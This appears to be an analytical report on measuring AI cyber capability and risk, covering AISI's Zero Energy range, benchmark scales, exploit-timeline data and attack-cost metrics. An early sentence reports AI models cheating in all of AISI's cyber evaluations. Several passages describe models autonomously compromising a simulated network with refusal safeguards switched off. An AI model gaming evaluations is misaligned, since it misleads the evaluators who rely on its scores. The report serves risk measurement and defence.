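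Evaluators also set a limit on how much computing a model may use, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising this limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a recorded success doesn't always reflect the intended skill. It also may not if the answers were in the model's training data.

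### The Zero Energy result

The strongest result so far comes from a range called Zero Energy, which simulates the computers of a fictional firm with valuable research. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by its designers for the model to find. The models started from a machine on the network with no login details, and their only instruction was to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

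AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

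Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many of the test's conditions, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models had no internet access. The conditions don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Condition | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the safeguards that make models refuse to help with hacking | Easier than with the public version |
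| Nobody monitored the network or responded to the intrusion | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach internal services from the start | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off | Easier |
| The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Harder |

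Because of the router error, the models could pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't first have to break into the computers facing the outside. The test therefore mostly measured what a model can do after an initial break-in. AISI plans to test the break-in and what follows separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

Chance is a much smaller problem, because twelve successes in a row would have had less than a 5% probability if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model can reliably defeat Zero Energy but don't show that it can defeat other companies.

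AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the models' skill. They can do at least this much, and a larger budget, better tools or a human partner might help them do more. But the result isn't a floor for their success against real companies, where a security team might notice an intruder at some point in 15 hours. With safeguards on, a low score could also mean that a model refused rather than that it lacked the skill, and refusals distort cost figures as well. Refusals affect defenders too, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were running into high refusal rates from the leading models.

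### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Since benchmarks differ in difficulty and each one soon becomes too easy, researchers have looked for ways to link them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapt item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. They give each model *m* a capability *C*<sub>m</sub> and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*<sub>b</sub>, and assume that

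score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α*<sub>b</sub> is high when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

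The formula implies that the odds of success equal exp(*α*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)). Equal gains in capability therefore multiply the odds by equal amounts, so the odds are the right way to compare scores on one benchmark, such as the 30% and 60% in the example. Going from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5, which takes a capability gain of 1.25 / *α*<sub>b</sub> units. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the rise takes over two years on a benchmark with a slope (*α*<sub>b</sub>) of 1 and about nine months on one with a slope of 3.

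The result is an interval scale in Stevens's sense. The model fits the data equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties are stretched or shifted together and the slopes are adjusted to match, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gap between them is about twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but GPT-5's 66% higher score doesn't mean it is 66% more capable than GPT-4, because the zero point is arbitrary.

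A task time horizon has more intuitive units. It measures how long people need for the tasks that an AI system completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well (*R*² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). On their fitted line, the time horizon grows about 48 times longer from GPT-4 to GPT-5. AISI computes time horizons for security tasks alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit is very low compared with the 73.1 million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used in Zero Energy.

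Some evidence suggests that the single scale isn't an accident of one dataset. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the model to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, in their method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence. Working with tasks avoids this flaw. But a single number hides specialization. Claude models do better at coding than their general capability predicts and worse on a test with images, and a model could be much better at hacking than its overall score suggests.

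Even a perfect capability scale would not measure defense. The formula includes the difficulty of a test, which the test's designers choose, but not the difficulty of attacking an actual company. In principle, someone could put attack and defense on the same scale by building a new cyber range every year that copied a typical company's defenses and tracking how the difficulty changed. This would take a long series of ranges, and AISI can't yet say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

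Greater capability also helps both attackers and defenders. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes using that model and others to find and fix an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs. A model that is better at finding flaws helps Firefox users if Mozilla finds them before attackers do, but the capability score is the same either way. Some researchers ask experts to estimate what a given score means for risk, though this method has its own difficulties.

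### Benchmarks as early warning

The best argument for including benchmarks in a scorecard is that they can reveal a capability before criminals have it, whereas loss figures are only available after the damage. In the summer of 2026, after preliminary tests of its unreleased Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help. In response, OpenAI tested its safeguards more heavily, tightened its security controls and delayed the release. The lack of defenders in a test hardly matters for this purpose, because success under easy conditions is a reason to start preparing for success under harder ones.

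The warning also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and which nobody can withdraw. AISI found that these models match the cyber performance of the best closed models after 4 to 7 months, but cautions that this estimate may not hold for the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If it does, defenders can use a new frontier score to estimate roughly when anyone could have the same capability. The 4 to 7 month lag is shorter than the 243 days, or about eight months, that organizations take on average to patch, according to Healey.

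The scale's main drawback is false alarms. In Ho and colleagues' tests on simulated data, it usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which progress had not sped up. They recommend using it only to decide what to investigate further. Single scores may also raise false alarms. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of Ho and colleagues' work, notes that GPT-5.5 equaled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The benchmarks may still have measured the model's skill correctly, since safeguards or a lack of willing attackers could explain why no catastrophe followed. But the case shows that the date on which a model reaches a score is a poor predictor of when people will be harmed.

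## What exploit timelines measure

Exploit timelines record what attackers did with flaws in real software, so they measure something closer to harm than benchmarks, which test what an AI system can do. Their headline figure has fallen from years to hours since 2018, and many well-known security experts cite the fall as a sign that defenders are running out of time.

### Different clocks with the same name

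Researchers who measure time to exploit start and stop the clock at different events. They may start it when someone first describes the flaw in public, when a patch comes out, or when the flaw gets a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for flaws. They may stop it when someone publishes exploit code, when someone observes an attack, or when an agency lists the flaw as exploited. The best-known list of this kind is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

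The choice can change the result from days to months. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects yearly figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response company. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a count by the security company CrowdStrike. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) calculates the delay for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalog.

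| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch available | First exploitation | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Exploit code published | First exploitation | Within 48 hours for 91% of flaws; 35 minutes in the fastest case |
| Heaton | CVE record published | CISA lists the flaw | Median of 272 days |

Mandiant's figure for 2025 is negative because attackers typically used a flaw about a week before a patch existed. Heaton's figure is so much larger partly because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has noticed and confirmed an attack. The catalog also includes many old flaws, with 46.9% of its entries added more than a year after the flaw was published.

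Researchers also disagree about how to treat the fastest cases. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses the same catalog but leaves out 131 flaws with a delay of zero and 131 with a negative delay, about 16% of the total. Leaving them out makes sense for a model of how risk changes after disclosure, but it removes the attacks that give defenders the least warning.

The type of average matters too. Householder and colleagues found that exploit code appeared after a median of 2 days but a mean of 91, because very slow cases raised the mean (cited in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed*, 2026).

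### The Zero Day Clock

The most prominent of these measures is the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp, chief information security officer at the company Sysdig, launched in early 2026. Its supporters include Schneier and Jeff Moss, who founded the hacker conference DEF CON. For each flaw that attackers are known to have used, it calculates

time to exploit = date of first exploitation signal − date of publication in the NVD.

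The NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes CVE records with added details. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* reports that 74% of the exploitation dates come from a list kept by the security company VulnCheck and 7% from CISA's catalog. The other 19% are dates on which exploit code became public, used in place of attack dates for flaws from before 2022, when few people recorded attacks systematically. The dataset includes about 1.5% of the flaws published since 2018, because nobody has confirmed attacks on the rest.

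According to its *Methodology*, Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number and records a delay of zero when publication and exploitation fall on the same day. If exploitation came first, the delay is negative. The website keeps negative delays down to −180 days and drops anything lower as a probable error. That cutoff may remove some real attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

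An earlier version of the Zero Day Clock treated all negative delays as zero when calculating medians. This doesn't change a median above zero, because the negative values are still below it after being raised to zero. More seriously, the earlier version measured each delay up to the date exploit code appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing software. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject GitHub pages presented as exploits because they contain no exploit code, and that AI-written fakes are now common for high-profile flaws. The website has since stopped using GitHub dates in its calculation.

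These were the results in May 2026. The mean leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of delays, except in very small groups:

| Year of CVE number | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Delay of zero or less | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
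| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 (part) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

The means help explain Healey's drop from ten months to three hours in five years. Ten months matches the 2021 mean of 304 days, and three hours matches the 2026 mean as of July 1, when the year's group had grown to about 73 flaws. In May, the 2026 mean had been 2.4 days. Healey's three-hour figure therefore seems to rest on a few dozen flaws, and the mean it matches fell by a factor of about twenty in two months.

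The website also fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians,

median = *a* × e<sup>−*b* × (year − 2018)</sup>,

by choosing the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports that the curve fits very well (*R*² = 0.98) and reaches a median of one day in 2028. But the actual median was already below one day for 2024. Fitting the same formula to the medians in the table gives about 19 days for 2024 and 10 days for 2025, against actual values of 0.5 and 0. The *R*² is high anyway because the early medians are in the hundreds, so an error of 19 days hardly counts beside them.

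Although the curve summarizes 2018 to 2020 well, it is a poor basis for forecasts. Tom's Hardware nevertheless reported the website's prediction that the mean would fall to one hour in 2027 and eventually to one minute.

### What the dates record

The blogger Jericho published a detailed critique in *Zero Day Clock* in March 2026. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, and so has long experience with such dates but also an interest in showing that free data is worse.

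The first objection was that the website gave two definitions of the exploit timeline. One ended the timeline at confirmed exploitation and the other when an exploit became available, and these events can be months apart. The website's later text uses only the first definition, although it still takes dates for the older flaws from exploit code.

Jericho also objected to the starting date. A CVE record can appear long after public discussion of a flaw begins, and in one extreme case a record numbered 1999 covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on January 1, attackers first use it on February 1, and its CVE record appears on March 1. The true delay is 31 days, but the Zero Day Clock would record −28 and count the flaw as a zero-day. This may partly explain why the website had 320 zero-days for 2024 when VulnDB had 89.

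The third objection is that exploitation in the early years may have been recorded late. VulnCheck was founded in 2021, and CISA's catalog opened that November. Before then, many intrusion detection systems recognized general types of attack without linking them to a CVE number. If attackers used a 2018 flaw within a week but nobody recorded the attack until 2021, the flaw appears to have taken three years to exploit. Jericho concluded that the chart mostly reflects bias in the data, but conceded that this was almost impossible to prove without the raw data.

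In November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of Luxembourg's computer incident response center traced the dates for 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities back to their source records. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the vulnerabilities, but dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. Of the 3,756 usable exploitation dates, 2,401 were the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 were the first detection by a sensor, usually a honeypot (a decoy computer that records attempts to break in).

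Catalogs also add old flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on the day its catalog opened. In the study, 1,041 of the exploitation dates fell on days when someone listed or imported a backlog, so those dates are almost no help in determining when attacks began.

After setting those aside, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had both a patch date and an exploitation date for 455 flaws. The patch came first for 307, the exploitation evidence came first for 59, and the order was unclear for 89. Among the 59, the patch followed after a median of 7.6 days. This interval usually ran from a catalog listing to the first recorded fix, which often came from a company that redistributes the software. The true gap could be longer, because attacks may have begun before the listing, or shorter, because the original developer may have fixed the flaw before the recorded fix.

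The study also shows how easily database errors can create false zero-days. In the first run, a data collector had labeled the publication of exploit code as an attack, so 40% of the exploitation dates were really publication dates. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. Another catalog had copied 11% of its listing dates from the time the CVE record appeared. Using those dates would have raised the final count from 69 to 157. These errors were in the Luxembourg data, not the Zero Day Clock's, but they make a gap like the one between 320 and 89 much less surprising.

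Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics sells AI-based defenses, tested the decline in July 2026 with 1,632 flaws from the European Union Vulnerability Database. This time, the measured period ended when a flaw entered the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023, and it stayed in single digits afterward. Mayoral-Vilches disregards flaws published before CISA's catalog opened and still finds the decline. But 99.8% of the European records are also in CISA's catalog, so the result isn't independent confirmation, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges. It does show that the decline doesn't depend on one dating rule.

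The 2021 figure is still doubtful. If flaws appeared evenly through 2021 and attackers used each one immediately, half would still show a delay of at least four months because the catalog had not yet opened. The drop from 24 days to 5 is better evidence, since the catalog existed throughout both years. Most of the decline between 2018 and 2023 came before AI agents could do much hacking, so Mayoral-Vilches doesn't attribute it to them.

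### How short follow-up lowers a median

Even if every date were accurate, the data for recent years would leave out slow exploits that have not happened yet. Suppose that five of the flaws disclosed each year are eventually exploited, and that attackers first use them 10, 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 days after disclosure. The only difference between years is how long researchers have been watching.

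| Days of follow-up | Delays seen so far | Median | Share exploited within 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or more | 10, 100, 400, 1,000, 2,000 | 400 days | 20% |
| 550 | 10, 100, 400 | 100 days | 33% |
| 200 | 10, 100 | 55 days | 50% |

A chart of these medians would show time to exploit falling from 400 days to 55, even though attackers were no faster than before. The share of very fast exploits would also rise from a fifth to a half. Statisticians call this right truncation because cases further to the right on a time axis are missing from the data altogether.

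Right-censoring is an easier problem, in which the unfinished cases are in the data but their end dates are unknown. Cyentia, a research company, gives the example of 1,000 flaws found on companies' machines, of which 750 had been fixed and 250 were still open. The median time to fix the 750 was 20 days, but this figure leaves out the slowest quarter of flaws and would have been even lower in a shorter study. A survival curve, which medical researchers use to follow patients, counts each open flaw for as long as anyone has observed it. On Cyentia's curve, about 36% of flaws are still open after three months.

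The Zero Day Clock lists right-censoring as a limitation that biases recent values downward. But its dataset excludes flaws that nobody has exploited yet, so the problem is truncation, and a survival curve drawn from the same data doesn't solve it. For flaws published in the first half of 2026, such a curve had to reach zero by July because it included only flaws that attackers had already exploited.

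Grouping flaws by the date they were listed as exploited gives a much lower share exploited by the day of publication. Penligent's *Zero-Day Exploits Are Breaking Vulnerability Management* cites VulnCheck's figures for 495 flaws that joined VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day of publication, compared with 68% in the Zero Day Clock's 2026 group. VulnCheck's group includes old flaws newly listed as exploited, while the Zero Day Clock's includes only new flaws. Grouping by listing date has its own bias, since adding a backlog of old flaws makes attackers look slower.

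Truncation can't explain the whole decline, though, because it only removes slow cases, and the number of fast ones has grown. Multiplying the shares in the Zero Day Clock's table by the group sizes gives about 52 flaws with a delay of zero or less for 2018, 153 for 2022 and 298 for 2024. This is some of the best evidence in the table that attackers have sped up, but it isn't conclusive, because better monitoring, wrong dates and a larger number of published flaws could also raise the count.

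A fairer method tracks every published flaw for the same length of time and measures what share attackers used. Zero Day Clock uses this method for one chart on its redesigned website, which was online by September 2026. Within 90 days of publication, attackers had used 2.7% of flaws rated Critical and 0.92% of those rated High. Zero Day Clock also warns on the new website that its exploitation counts use the date of a catalog listing, "not when exploitation began."

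### Whether faster exploitation favors attackers

If attackers are exploiting flaws sooner, the trend can be read in two ways. Healey and Jain treat the drop in Google's time-to-exploit figure from 63 days to five as a positive sign, "perhaps because companies are patching more quickly," which would leave attackers less time to act. The Zero Day Clock presents the same kind of trend as a collapse in the time defenders have to respond. Both explanations predict a shorter time to exploit, so the indicator can't be used to tell which is right.

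Patching speed is the most direct test. If defenders are putting pressure on attackers, owners should be fixing exploited flaws sooner than they used to. Cobalt's figures support this, but only for its own security-conscious clients. Broader evidence is less encouraging:

- Edgescan, another security testing company, reports 48 to 76 days to fix severe flaws, according to xm4ch1ne, who describes the figure as flat.
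- Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.
- Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* covers more than a billion patching records from 10,000 organizations over four years. The share of critical flaws still open after a week got worse, and so did the share open after a month.

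Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from alarming figures. It also reports that the volume of critical vulnerabilities rose 6.5-fold, so organizations may have fixed far more flaws while falling further behind. Even so, its data contradicts the claim that faster patching has forced attackers to hurry, at least for organizations in general. The claim may still hold for the well-run companies that Cobalt sees.

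The age of the flaws that attackers use is another test. If patching had closed off the old ones, attackers should have largely abandoned them. In the first week of September 2026, honeypots still recorded attempts to exploit flaws with CVE numbers from 2017, 2018 and 2019, in products from PHPUnit, Fortinet and Citrix. This is only weak evidence against the optimistic explanation, because an automated scan for an old flaw takes almost no effort and attackers may keep trying even if it rarely works.

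Negative delays, where attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, don't settle the dispute either. Faster patching could not have stopped the first attack, but on Healey and Jain's reasoning, a shift to zero-days can also be a good sign. The explanations differ more clearly on spending, because attackers under pressure should be paying more for each successful attack, while attackers with better tools should be paying less.

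For now, the patching data makes the pessimistic reading more plausible for most organizations. Treating a shorter time to exploit as good news in a scorecard would require evidence that patching had also sped up in the same organizations and for the same flaws.

### Comparing attacks with patching

Cyentia and the security company Kenna developed a way to study attacks and patching together. The seventh volume of Kenna's *Prioritization to Prediction* uses Kenna's patching records from nearly 500 organizations with 13 million active machines and other assets, along with records of attacks that devices from the security company Fortinet had detected. It covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, so its results predate the current AI models, but the method would work equally well on new data.

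For each group of flaws, Cyentia drew two curves starting at the publication of the CVE record. One shows the percentage of fixes that organizations had applied by each date, and the other shows the percentage of all detected exploitation that had taken place. If the patching curve is higher, defenders are ahead. The score for a software vendor is the area under the patching curve minus the area under the exploitation curve. In a simplified form, with *F*(*t*) for patching, *A*(*t*) for attacks and a study lasting *T* months, this is

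score = (1/*T*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (*F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*)) d*t*.

When both curves reach 100% within the study, the score is the average attack time minus the average fix time, all divided by *T*. Suppose organizations fix half their machines after 2 months and the rest after 12, while half the attacks come after 6 months and the rest after 18. The average fix comes after 7 months and the average attack after 12. Over 24 months, the score is 5/24, or about 0.21 in the defenders' favor.

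When Cyentia combined all vendors in the real data, patching was ahead of exploitation for the whole two years. Individual vendors' scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.53, and 10 of the 24 were negative. Google and Microsoft did best. Organizations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, compared with about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Cyentia credits frequent automatic updates for part of the difference. Defenders were ahead for only 3 of the 24 months on products from Siemens and WordPress. The exploitation curves varied much less between vendors, which suggests that patching mostly determined who was ahead.

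The study also shows that the first attack on a flaw is a poor guide to the rest. Attackers had used 17% of the exploited flaws at least once by the first day security products could recognize the attack, but less than 0.2% of all the exploitation Cyentia counted took place on that day. Cyentia describes the spread of attacks as gradual.

In the invented example, suppose there are 1,000 attacks on randomly chosen machines, 500 at 6 months and 500 at 18 months. Half of the machines are unpatched at 6 months and none are at 18 months, so 250 attacks reach a vulnerable machine on average. Moving a single attack from month 6 to the day of disclosure, when every machine is unpatched, cuts time to exploit from six months to zero but raises the expected number of attacks that reach a vulnerable machine only to 250.5. Moving all 500 of the earlier attacks to that day would also cut time to exploit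 to zero, but it would double the expected number to 500.

When someone published exploit code before a patch was available, the timing of many attacks shifted at once. Exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first, and fixes came about 10 days later. A scorecard that tracked only the first attack could miss most of that change.

The method has its own weaknesses. The curves track the same flaws but in different sets of organizations, Kenna's customers and Fortinet's. Detected exploitation includes failed attempts. And because each curve is a percentage of its own total, the score doesn't reflect the number of attacks. It would stay the same if AI let attackers launch ten times as many on the same schedule.

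## Cost per successful attack as a common unit

The dispute over faster exploitation would be much easier to settle if defenders knew whether a successful attack costs more or less than it used to. Cost per successful attack is an attacker's total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successful attacks.

Money is also a natural candidate for the common unit of a whole scorecard, because most of the other indicators ought to affect the cost of an attack. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter argued that the cost of breaking into a system is an effective measure of its security, and that developers can track it from the first tests until they retire the product. Schechter complained that developers had little reason to make software secure while nobody could measure security well enough for them to compete on it.

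### From attempts to successes

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and the attacker keeps trying until one works. Call the expected total cost *E*. The attacker always pays for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead. Therefore

*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *E*,

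which gives *E* = *c*/*p*. If an attempt costs $200 and works one time in twenty, a success costs $4,000 on average.

The formula can combine indicators that have no unit in common. In the invented example, adoption rose from 80% to 95% and the AI's exploit score rose from 30% to 60%. Assuming a perfect defense, the chance of a successful attack on a random target fell from 6% to 3%. If an attempt costs $1,000 in both years, the cost of a success doubles from about $16,700 to $33,300, and defenders have gained. If AI also cuts the cost of an attempt to $100 in the second year, the cost of a success falls to about $3,300, a fifth of its original level, and attackers have gained. Comparing the two original percentages could not have revealed this, because neither includes the price of an attempt.

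### When attempts are not independent

Trying again often helps less than the formula assumes. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an AI model the patch for a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asks it for a program that triggers the flaw. Attackers usually need such a program before they can write an exploit. The researchers tested the system on 100 flaws from a Google scheme that rewards working Linux exploits.

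The better of two models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, triggered 56 of the flaws in one run and 52 in another. If every flaw had the same chance of being triggered in each run, about 79 should have been triggered at least once, but only 63 were. A third run on the remaining flaws triggered one more, and further runs triggered none. For the last 36 flaws, the cost per success with this system was effectively infinite, however cheap each attempt was.

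An average success rate can therefore give the wrong cost. Suppose attacks work 90% of the time on half of all companies and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. A criminal who moves on to a new random company after every failure pays 2*c* per success, as the average implies. A spy who uses the same tools but needs to get into one particular company in this group pays 1.1*c* if it is weak and 10*c* if it is strong, or about 5.6*c* on average.

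Attempts can also affect each other. A failure may teach the attacker something useful, or it may alert the defender, who then changes the passwords. And attackers pay some costs only once, such as the cost of developing a tool. If preparation costs *F* and the attacker goes on to succeed *N* times, the cost per success is

*F*/*N* + *c*/*p*.

An expensive tool can be a cheap way to attack if it works on enough victims.

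### What the cost should include

Published costs of AI attacks usually cover only the fees for running the model, as does the $168 median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the Zero Energy network. A real attacker has other expenses:

- Labor, to choose targets, direct the model, check its results and turn access into money.
- Access, such as a stolen password or a foothold inside the network, which the models in Zero Energy received for free.
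- Infrastructure, including servers and accounts that hide who is behind the attack.
- The risk of arrest, which is the chance of being caught times what the attacker would pay to avoid the punishment.

The last item can easily matter as much as the model's fees. If an attacker would pay $1 million to avoid a prison term, and each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, that risk adds $100 to the cost of every attempt. Hackers who work for a government and never leave the country may face almost no such risk, so the same attack would cost them less.

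Researchers have little data on most of these items. *Economics of Information Security*, which covers a later paper by Schechter, notes that many of the variables change rapidly and are hard to determine. For example, an estimate of attackers' costs depends on how strong the product is, which is what the estimate is supposed to measure.

An estimate of attackers' costs depends on how strong the product is, which is what the estimate is supposed to show.

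### Bit security and the fall of HAWK

Cryptographers already use a unit that combines effort and probability. They say that a system has *n* bits of security if breaking it costs about as much as finding a key among 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. For problems such as forging a signature, Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, give the standard definition as

bit security = log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/*ε*),

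where *T* is the attack's running time, *ε* is its probability of success, and the attack is the one that makes the result smallest. This is *c*/*p* on a logarithmic scale, with computing time in place of money. An attack that takes 2<sup>40</sup> steps and works once in 2<sup>20</sup> tries counts as 60 bits, the same as one that takes 2<sup>60</sup> steps and always works. The justification is also the same, since an attacker can repeat the attack about 1/*ε* times.

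Repetition helps only if the attacker can recognize a success, as when a forged signature passes the check. An attacker who has to guess which of two possibilities is true can't tell from a single guess whether it was right. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu explain that replacing *ε* with the attacker's edge over a coin toss leads to paradoxes, and the definition they favor squares the edge when the attacker always answers. An attacker who guesses right 51% of the time has an edge of 0.02, so the definition divides *T* by 0.0004.

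Bit security can fall suddenly, as it did for HAWK in 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and it was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years and estimated that recovering a key in its small version, HAWK-256, would take 2<sup>64</sup> operations. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack by Claude Mythos Preview that lowers this to 2<sup>38</sup>, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage fees, with guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

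Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys are still impractical to attack. But the case exposes a weakness in any estimate of what an attack costs. The cost is defined by the cheapest possible attack, but cryptographers can calculate only the cheapest one they know. A 2<sup>38</sup> attack on HAWK-256 had always been possible, so a chart of its strength would have shown a collapse in July 2026 even though only people's knowledge had changed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. Someone else could therefore have found it earlier without disclosing it.

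The $100,000 is a preparation cost, *F*, rather than a cost per victim. If people had been using HAWK-256 and an attacker had recovered 1,000 keys, the discovery would have added $100 to the cost of each key. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. The model discovered Anthropic's other attack, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

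### What counts as a success

The choice of denominator can change a cost by a factor of hundreds. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, while the whole search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

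| What the calculation counts | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| The serious bug, with only the run that found it | Under $50 |
| The serious bug, with all thousand runs | Under $20,000 |
| Any finding, with all runs and an assumed total of 50 | Under $400 |

Carlini and colleagues write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The relevant figure is $20,000 for an attacker who specifically needs to crash OpenBSD machines, and about $400 for a developer who wants to fix as many bugs as possible. Neither is the cost of a successful attack, which also requires turning a bug into an exploit and using it on somebody.

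Even the $20,000 is a rough estimate because it rests on a single success. If the runs had been a thousand independent trials at $20 each, one success would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true cost per success from about $3,600 to $790,000. The runs weren't really independent, because the researchers told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file.

The Linux study allows a cleaner comparison, because Pu and colleagues report the costs of successful and failed runs separately:

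| Model | Flaws triggered | Average successful run | Average run | Total cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 of 100 | $2.49 | $4.02 | About $7.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 47 of 100 | $2.57 | $4.66 | About $9.90 |

The last column divides total spending by the number of successes, so it is the one that matches *c*/*p*. For the better model, it is nearly three times the cost of a successful run, partly because failed runs went on longer and cost more than twice as much. The weaker model costs about 38% more per success, but the two seem almost equally cheap if only successful runs are counted.

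### Attack and defense on one cost axis

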